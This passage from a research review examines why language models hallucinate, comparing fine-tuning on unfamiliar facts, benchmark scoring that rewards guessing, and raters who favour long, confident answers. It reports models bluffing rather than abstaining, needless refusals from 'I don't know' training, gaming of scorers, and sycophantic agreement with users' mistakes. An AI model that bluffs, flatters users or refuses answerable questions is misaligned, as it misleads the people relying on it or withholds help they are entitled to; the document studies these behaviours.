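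The answers written with search were much more accurate than the model's own, yet fine-tuning on them produced a less accurate model. The difference was 2.2 points, which is small for a test on 183 people, but preference training with DPO caused a much larger drop in accuracy. When Lin and colleagues marked the search-assisted biography as the better one in each pair, the trained model wrote nearly three false facts for every true one.

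Lin and colleagues argue that the better answers contained facts the model did not know, so training on them encouraged it to state unfamiliar things. A preference for length does not easily explain the results. The better biographies, written with the help of search, averaged about 34 claims and the model's own about 36, so the pairs did not reward extra claims. After training, the model wrote about 48 claims per biography, and all of the increase was in false claims.

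More careful raters would not have prevented this. A rater who knew every fact would usually have chosen the search-assisted biography, and training on that choice produced the worst model in the table. Such a rater would have disagreed with Lin and colleagues' labels only when the search-assisted biography was less accurate. The verification-failure view does not readily explain this result, because it attributes hallucination to errors that raters miss.

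That result is an extreme case, though. In RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it, raters rank answers that models have written without outside help. The DPO run on pairs of the model's own answers is closer to this practice, and in that run accurate judgments did raise the score, to 41.6. The two runs suggest that accurate checking helps when the compared answers come from the model's own knowledge, and can do harm when they do not.

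The table also limits what the knowledge-gap view can explain. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote 22 false facts per biography, against 14 true ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the search-assisted answers added fewer than two false facts. Since the errors mostly date from pretraining, someone who holds the knowledge-gap view has to argue either that fine-tuning should have taught the model to hold back and did not, or that much larger amounts of unfamiliar material do much more damage. Lin and colleagues tested one small model on one task, with an automatic scorer and no human raters, so the pilot cannot establish how large the effect was in commercial models.

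### Fine-tuning within a model's knowledge

If unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data cause hallucination, developers can leave them out, replace them, change their labels or weaken their effect on training, all of which researchers have tried.

The simplest remedy is to leave Unknown examples out of the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues found that this largely prevented the late fall in accuracy. They also report that Meta's developers made sure the fine-tuning examples for the Llama 3 models, released in 2024, matched what the models had learned in pretraining. But too strict a filter can lower accuracy. A model that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts reached 40.5% on the full test, while one trained on MaybeKnown facts reached 43.6%, because it got better at recalling facts that it knew unreliably.

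In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They had a model pick out the instructions that called for facts, and replaced the human answers to those with answers from the pretrained model itself. In the preference training that followed, they added pairs chosen for accuracy to the usual pairs chosen for following instructions. Together the two changes raised FActScore by 5.6 points over ordinary training without making the model worse at following instructions. The gain cannot be credited to the replaced answers alone, and Lin and colleagues also attribute hallucination to rewards that favour longer answers.

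Relabelling unknown questions "I don't know" can make a model decline questions it would otherwise get right, and accuracy on the answered questions alone can hide this. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown questions in a half-Unknown training set, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That made it right on about 36% of all the questions and wrong on 22%, while the ordinary model answered everything and was right on 43% and wrong on 57%. The relabelled model made far fewer errors, but it also declined some questions that the ordinary model got right, which is the needless refusal Goldberg had warned about.

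An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trace part of this needless refusal to bad labels. Earlier methods treat a question as known if the model answers it correctly once, which counts lucky guesses as knowledge and formatting mistakes as ignorance. An and colleagues instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether it can answer correctly. They then fine-tune only on the 25% of questions where the probe is most confident. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, Llama 3 8B scored 56.3 out of 100 for abstention and 61.4 for answering known questions when it was only instructed to admit uncertainty. An older relabelling method raised the abstention score to 78.1 but lowered the score for known questions to 47.0. The probe-based method kept the improvement in abstention and lowered the score for known questions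 only to 54.0. Better information about what the model knows therefore reduced needless refusal but did not eliminate it.

Other methods keep the unfamiliar examples and change how the model learns from them. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) trained models on real user questions with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, which is the kind of copying Goldberg warned against. They scored each sentence for how likely its facts were to be unsupported, and added the risk of any sentences it relied on. Where an answer stated a risky fact, they added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, weighted by the risk, to the training loss. Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's next token, so the penalty grows with the model's confidence in that token. It applies only where that token is already the model's first choice and would stay so after the correction. Xu and colleagues report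 better factual scores on several models, but say that the penalty works best when it is mild and involves a trade-off with general ability. Their question-answering tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they are weak evidence about answers from memory.

Kaplan and colleagues borrowed a technique called self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on familiar facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities as it learned new facts. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. They also tried standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts it had known from 82.0% to 79.5% overall, a modest drop, at least for this very small model. With self-distillation, accuracy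 rose to 85.2%.

### Whether reinforcement learning repairs the damage

Chat models go through more training after supervised fine-tuning, and that training may undo some of the harm. Goldberg thought it would, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and invented ones will tend to score badly in the long run. Imitation gives the model no signal that it has invented anything. But a model that never writes "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so he suggested first teaching it the phrase by imitation.

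Kang and colleagues provide the most direct test. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. Both reward models learned from answers marked with FActScore, with two points for each true fact and minus three for each false one. The "standard" model learned from answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the "conservative" one from answers by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama usually got unfamiliar topics wrong, so the conservative model learned to score unfamiliar claims low.

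| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, and it helped far more with the conservative reward model. The model trained this way stated at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned model and many fewer false ones, so it had not simply learned to say less. But FActScore supplied the training labels and also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting that particular checker.

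The standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics, even though a checker with access to sources had labelled its training data. This happened because the data gave high scores to GPT-3.5's true claims about topics unfamiliar to Llama. A human rater with perfect knowledge could cause the same problem by approving obscure true claims. Accurate judgments are therefore not enough if the network trained on them cannot distinguish obscure truths from obscure falsehoods.

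Neither Kang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues used human raters, and Goldberg's argument for reinforcement learning assumes a scorer that catches invented answers. If raters miss half of those answers, then in the toy model of detection a model gains nothing by abstaining instead of guessing, unless abstaining earns a generous reward. The knowledge-gap view and the verification-failure view can therefore both be right about the same model, if imitation teaches it to answer beyond its knowledge and raters who cannot check its answers fail to stop it.

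## The view that scoring rewards a confident guess

On the guessing-incentive view, models would hallucinate even if every fine-tuning example stayed within what they know and raters could check every claim. This is because the tests that developers use to compare models give a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same score, zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the case for this view in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 after OpenAI released a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

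In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been acceptable. They argue that pretraining makes a model prone to plausible falsehoods, and that accuracy tests then give developers little reason to remove them.

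### How true text can produce a model that states falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text can still write false text. Their proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Anyone can use a language model as a judge by looking at how much probability it gives a text, so a model that writes without errors should also judge well. If the judging task is impossible, the model must make errors when it writes.

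Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Half of the judge's test consists of texts from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half consists of errors picked evenly from $E$. The judge calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Write $\text{err}$ for the chance that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test texts the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

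$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. When the judge accepts an error, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. When the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns the right total probability to the texts below the threshold, and when errors far outnumber valid texts, most of that probability goes to errors.

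The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small. The last term, $\delta$, measures a weak form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the share of training text they make up. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero because, if the two differed, rescaling the probability of those texts would improve the model's predictions.

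A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because the training text contains many other sentences. OpenAI's preprint gives a less extreme example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly. The bound therefore applies to models that predict text well, as pretrained models do. Later training can in principle remove the errors.

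### Facts that appear only once

The bound says most about facts that follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model that never saw the date can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question the data answer exactly once. For $N$ training examples, they show that with at least 99% probability

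$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The size of the dataset affects how close to 20% the guarantee comes. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms together take off about 2 percentage points, leaving 18%. With one million, they take off about 12, and the guarantee is much weaker.

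The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If one in five mentions of a birthday concerns a person who appears only once in the data, then roughly one in five new questions from the same source will concern a person who never appears. In the supplement to the article, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can do no better than chance on these questions, because someone could pick the correct answers at random after training without changing the model. They also describe a simple algorithm that nearly reaches the lower bound on errors. It memorises every fact it has seen, guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest, and abstains as often as the training text does.

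The theorem makes the strong assumptions that each fact has a single wording, that the answers are random, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic but expect error rates to be even higher when it doesn't hold. They say follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination and the singleton rate.

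Raters take no part in pretraining, so they cannot cause the errors that arise there. This fits the many false facts that Lin and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B's biographies before any fine-tuning. It counts against any version of the verification-failure view in which raters create most falsehoods, but not against the weaker version.

### Errors about facts the model has

Kalai and colleagues also attribute some errors to models representing a problem badly, rather than to missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", according to OpenAI's preprint. The model processes text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The singleton rate doesn't explain invented book and article references either, since real publications tend to appear in the data many times.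 The article suggests that poor representation may also cause these errors.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much more weight on errors of this sort. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the text described. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. The models made many errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. Hu and colleagues propose that an association that appeared more often in pretraining outweighs the fact that should settle the question.

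They found similar errors when they tested models on 500 everyday choices where the tempting option broke a practical constraint stated in the question. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of them and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

These results don't contradict the bound, which holds regardless of why the judge fails, but they do limit what better scoring could achieve. Both tests forced the model to choose, so it could not abstain. More importantly, a penalty for errors leads a model to abstain only if it has low confidence in its wrong answers, and a model that follows a strong but misleading association may be quite confident in them.

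### Why a guess beats an abstention

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know", but accuracy tests discourage them from doing so. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability $p$ of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. If a question has no right answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0.

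Suppose instead that a test gives one point for a right answer and takes off $L$ points for a wrong one, and that a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving a share $t$ of a point for abstaining, because guessing then has a higher expected score only when the chance $p$ of being right is above $t$. This matches the toy model of detection with raters who catch every error ($d=1$) and a reward $a=t$ for abstaining.

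Benchmarks that mark answers against a key catch wrong answers but still reward guessing, so human raters better equipped to check facts would not remove the incentive to guess.

Kalai and colleagues do note that many benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key, and that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Where that happens, a confident guess scores slightly more on average than its chance of being right, so poor checking adds to the incentive to guess.

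### What prominent benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Most came from two curated leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They added SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair answer that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower band, so WildBench may also favour bluffing.

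The review's ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some barely test knowledge. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so abstaining there would not mean admitting a missing fact. The review gives better evidence on SWE-bench, where a broken patch and an honest report of failure get the same score.

Some scoring already penalises errors. In 2026, Anthropic reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same plus-one, minus-one scale as AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They propose rewriting those benchmarks so that each question states its scoring rule, a format they call an open rubric. OpenAI's preprint lists several large exams for people that have penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks and printed the rule in their instructions,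 including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule would change which methods look good. They gave the full set of SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a safeguard in which each model answered twice and compared its answers, giving the first if they were consistent and abstaining if they weren't.

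The table shows the results, first with no rule in the question and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit. The shares of wrong answers are each model's accuracy minus its net score, and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right / wrong, no rule | Right / wrong, no rule, with safeguard | Right when told to guess | Right when told to guess, with safeguard |
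|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 46% | 47% |

When the question stated no rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have rejected it. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73. With a stated penalty of one point, it also raised every model's score, including Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

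The reversal at zero penalty is partly due to a change of method. A model told never to abstain can't use a safeguard that makes it abstain, so the researchers switched to a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. The 2-point gain comes from this second method. The experiment shows that a developer could use one safeguard with two settings without lowering the score on either kind of test, as long as the question makes clear which setting applies.

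Penalties would also have favoured the safeguard if the rule had not been stated. When wrong answers lost one point but the model wasn't told this, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 with the safeguard. Stating the rule makes the test fairer, because otherwise a model scores lower for caution on accuracy tests and for boldness on penalised tests, without being told which kind it is taking.

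With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro still got about 9% of questions wrong because its two answers agreed closely enough to pass. A penalty is least likely to remove this sort of error, since a repeated mistake is hard for the model to distinguish from knowledge.

### Whether models act on a stated rule

An open rubric can measure caution only if models respond to it. In the SimpleQA experiment, the four models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still guessed far too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher.

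Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties for wrong answers. They tested a range of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on three benchmarks with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, and telling them to decide based on their own confidence made almost no difference.

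Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if it had used its stated confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with scores adjusted for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5-mini would have improved from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they did not use. But both scores would have stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the stated confidence was too high. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports that leading models are "effectively penalty-blind" to penalties in the prompt, and proposes putting the penalty into the training reward instead.

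The disagreement with the SimpleQA experiment may come partly from wording. Kalai and colleagues told models the probability below which to abstain, while stating only a penalty leaves the model to calculate it. But they also tried error penalties in a small check and saw similar performance. The two teams also used different models and questions.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied what happens when models do abstain more. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. One set of prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Another added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

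| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. With the original wording, abstention fell as the threshold rose, which would not happen if a model followed the rule with fixed beliefs. One model's pattern of decisions was inconsistent with any such policy on 40% of questions.

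Moon then showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so the models did not have to judge their own accuracy. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the stated probability, but the threshold had little effect on their decisions when they had to rely on their own judgment.

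These models are much weaker than the ones in the SimpleQA experiment. When forced to answer, they got only 35% to 61% of questions right, so heavy abstention was sometimes sensible. Even so, the results show a weakness in open rubrics as a measure, because a model can score better on a test that heavily penalises wrong answers when a phrase triggers refusals, without weighing its chances of being right. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

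Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some tests. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability for overconfidence using questions with known answers, and let a program decide whether to release the answer. At a 50% threshold, this beat the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But when he made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that covered more obscure subjects, the method did worse than the line at a 75% threshold.

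Fine-tuning a model to follow thresholds also produced mixed results. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training. It should have answered more at the lower threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. Training on four thresholds instead of two put the answer rates in the right order, but the added instruction still undid the model's caution.

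This insensitivity to the stakes fits the guessing-incentive view, since we would expect it if developers had for years picked models by accuracy. But we would also expect it from fine-tuning on examples that always contain an answer, as Goldberg and Schulman argued, or from raters who dislike "I don't know". The view also can't rest on models calculating that a guess is worthwhile, because many still guess even when told in the prompt that it isn't.

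### From a scoreboard to a model

Benchmarks are mostly used to measure finished models, not to train them, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". On this view, benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by their benchmark scores and so favor methods that raise accuracy over methods that give up some accuracy for honesty. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers often use accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, against the wishes of its creators, and cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example.

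This is plausible, but the article doesn't document a case in which a developer dropped a safeguard because it lowered a score. Its experiment shows that a model with the safeguard would have scored lower. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim, since the model's frequent abstentions put it behind the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

In a new run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly when given no added instruction. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini, and 76.7% wrong. For every 100 questions, guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so a penalty of just over a tenth of a point per error would have made guessing lower the score. The incentive to guess is therefore strong only when errors carry no penalty, which supports the proposal for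 reform. The run also shows that an instruction can make a cautious model guess, so the default that developers choose matters a great deal.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the related criticism that the analysis identifies two contributors to hallucination, what the model cannot retrieve and what it gains by not abstaining, but does not separate them by experiment. A clean test would train two copies of a model identically except for the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues came close on a small scale when they found that models trained by reinforcement learning guessed if abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer. Because the scoring was the training signal, their result supports the claim that such scoring encourages guessing better than it supports the claim about leaderboards. When developers train on machine-checked rewards that score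 answers only as right or wrong, the incentive acts on the model directly rather than through leaderboards.

Users also rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that states the penalty for errors is less like ordinary use than one that doesn't. Someone still has to choose how cautious the model should be when the user hasn't said. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. The right gap depends on the question, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

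If people abandon a chatbot that declines half their questions, developers would have a reason to favour guessing even if every leaderboard punished errors. Kalai and colleagues did not measure what users prefer. Someone might reasonably want a guess that the model labels as a guess, and they accept that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves no room for one. But a user who prefers a confident answer because they can't tell that it is false is in the same position as the rater who didn't know the year of the battle. Reforming benchmarks would not remove that preference, because it comes from the user's inability to check the answer.

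## The view that raters reward detail and confidence

A rater can notice that an answer contains errors and still prefer it for being more informative. If raters do reward detail and confidence, better checking alone would not stop models from writing long, confident answers on subjects they have little information about.

Suppose a chat model writes two biographies of the same minor composer. The short one makes 10 claims, 9 of them true. The long one makes 20 claims, 15 of them true. The long biography gives six more true facts but five times as many false ones. Only 60% of its extra claims are true, because a model that starts with its most reliable facts has to fill the remaining space with less reliable ones. Min and colleagues found that facts late in actual model-written biographies were also less accurate.

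Suppose also that the rater gives one point for each claim they accept, takes off $c$ points for each false claim they catch, and catches a share $d$ of the false ones. On average, the long biography then beats the short one by

$$6 + 4(1-d) - 4dc = 10 - 4d(1+c)$$

A rater who catches every error ($d=1$) prefers the long biography unless $c$ is above 1.5. A rater who catches half the errors ($d=0.5$) prefers it unless $c$ is above 4. A taste for detail and poor checking therefore both push the model toward writing the long biography, and either can be enough to do so.

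Adding a claim to an answer is like guessing on a test. If raters could check every claim perfectly, an extra claim would raise the expected rating when its chance of being true is above $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for a false claim relative to the reward for a true one. Kalai and colleagues derive the same threshold for answering a question. Here the penalty depends on how much raters mind errors, not on a benchmark's rules.

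### How much of the reward is for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 7B on three sets of preferences. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

| Source of the preferences | Average length before / after reinforcement learning (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was the longer one | Correlation between length and reward score |
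|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters comparing long answers to questions (WebGPT data) | 100 / 230 | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 203 / 257 | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| Automatically generated pairs of chatbot replies | 59 / 94 | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

On the human-rated data, almost all of the gain came from length. The raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model turned this slight preference into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most of the training pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. When they balanced the human-rated data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

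Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave higher scores to answers closer to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, judges preferred the resulting model to its fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were OpenAI models simulating human annotators. The researchers warn that these judges may also favour length, and they did not check whether the longer answers were true.

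### What longer answers do to accuracy

Lin and colleagues provide that check in their main experiment. In the standard preference training they used for comparison, Llama 2 70B judged which of its own answers followed the instruction better. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a judge that likes detail, but not that human raters like detail.

This standard preference training made the model much better at following instructions. A GPT-4 judge preferred it to the fine-tuned version 72.9% of the time. But its biographies became 22% longer, and their FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. The next table shows what the extra text contained on three sets of prompts. The last column is calculated from the changes in the average counts.

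| Prompts | True / false claims per answer before | True / false claims per answer after | Share of added claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 30% |
| Factual questions from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA, a mixed set of questions that call for knowledge | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 87% |

In the biographies, more than two thirds of the added claims were false, as the illustration suggests will happen when a model is running out of facts. On FAVA, most of the added claims were true, but the FActScore, which averages over answers, still fell slightly, from 54.4 to 52.9. A preference for detail appears to do the most harm on subjects the model knows poorly.

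Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B, which human raters helped to train, followed instructions better than the model with standard preference training 66.2% of the time. Its biographies averaged 43.6 false claims and had a FActScore of only 33.2. Meta used different data throughout, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters.

Rewarding accuracy separately, by adding pairs chosen for it, raised the biographies' FActScore from 42.3 to 44.9 and cut false claims from 35.0 to 30.3. Lin and colleagues gained another 3.0 points of FActScore when they also changed the fine-tuning answers. The GPT-4 judge found the model with both changes about as helpful as the standard one, preferring it 51.2% of the time.

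When Lin and colleagues trained only on the accuracy pairs, the model's FActScore rose to 47.1, but it won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard model on following instructions. A single preference score has to balance the two goals, and standard training favored instruction following over accuracy.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how errors in models' answers affect people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important, and another group marked specific errors in the same answers. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score by 0.95, and a factual error lowered it by 0.35. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded more for answering wrongly than for declining. The penalty for factual errors may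 have been small because the people giving overall scores did not mind the errors, or because they did not notice them.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. They compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those they found themselves in a sample of the answers.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
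|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors of the three, but crowdworkers noticed the fewest in them. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers and about a tenth of those in authoritative ones. The cautious answers were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but other crowdworkers gave them the lowest overall ratings.

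The crowdworkers could have checked the facts, since their instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both answers while looking for several kinds of error.

This result also supports the verification-failure view. In the toy model of detection, confident wording lowers $d$, so training that rewards a confident tone also makes errors harder to catch. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that RLHF makes models sound more confident. When people rated their answers equally good, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model not trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

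### Taste or inability

One way to tell whether raters prefer detail or just can't check facts is to point out the errors before they choose. Suppose a rater sees both biographies of the composer with every false claim marked. If they switch to the short one, they had been missing errors. If they still choose the long one, they value the extra facts more than they mind the false ones. None of the following studies ran exactly this test on human raters, but several provide relevant evidence.

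Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers go through the list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores followed the errors more closely than did the scores of people who had not seen the list. This suggests that raters care more about errors once they look for them, which supports inattention over taste as the explanation. However, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a general impression of an answer could have influenced both. Hosking and colleagues saw this happen when crowdworkers marked an answer shown next to the wrong question as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

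*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers and found that they tended to skip the later parts, especially of the answer they rejected. They were also more likely to reread the answer they chose. A rater who skips the end of a long answer can reward its length without seeing its least reliable claims.

Some raters appear to weigh detail and errors differently from others. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 annotator disagreements from each of two datasets. Annotators disagreed about how much detail an answer should give, and sometimes about how much an error mattered. If raters differ in this way, pointing out errors would change only some of their choices.

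### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can also lead models to make false claims. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

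Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that had helped to train Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, on answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding an explanation therefore helped the correction, as a preference for detail would predict. The false answers were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts for its high score from a related reward model.

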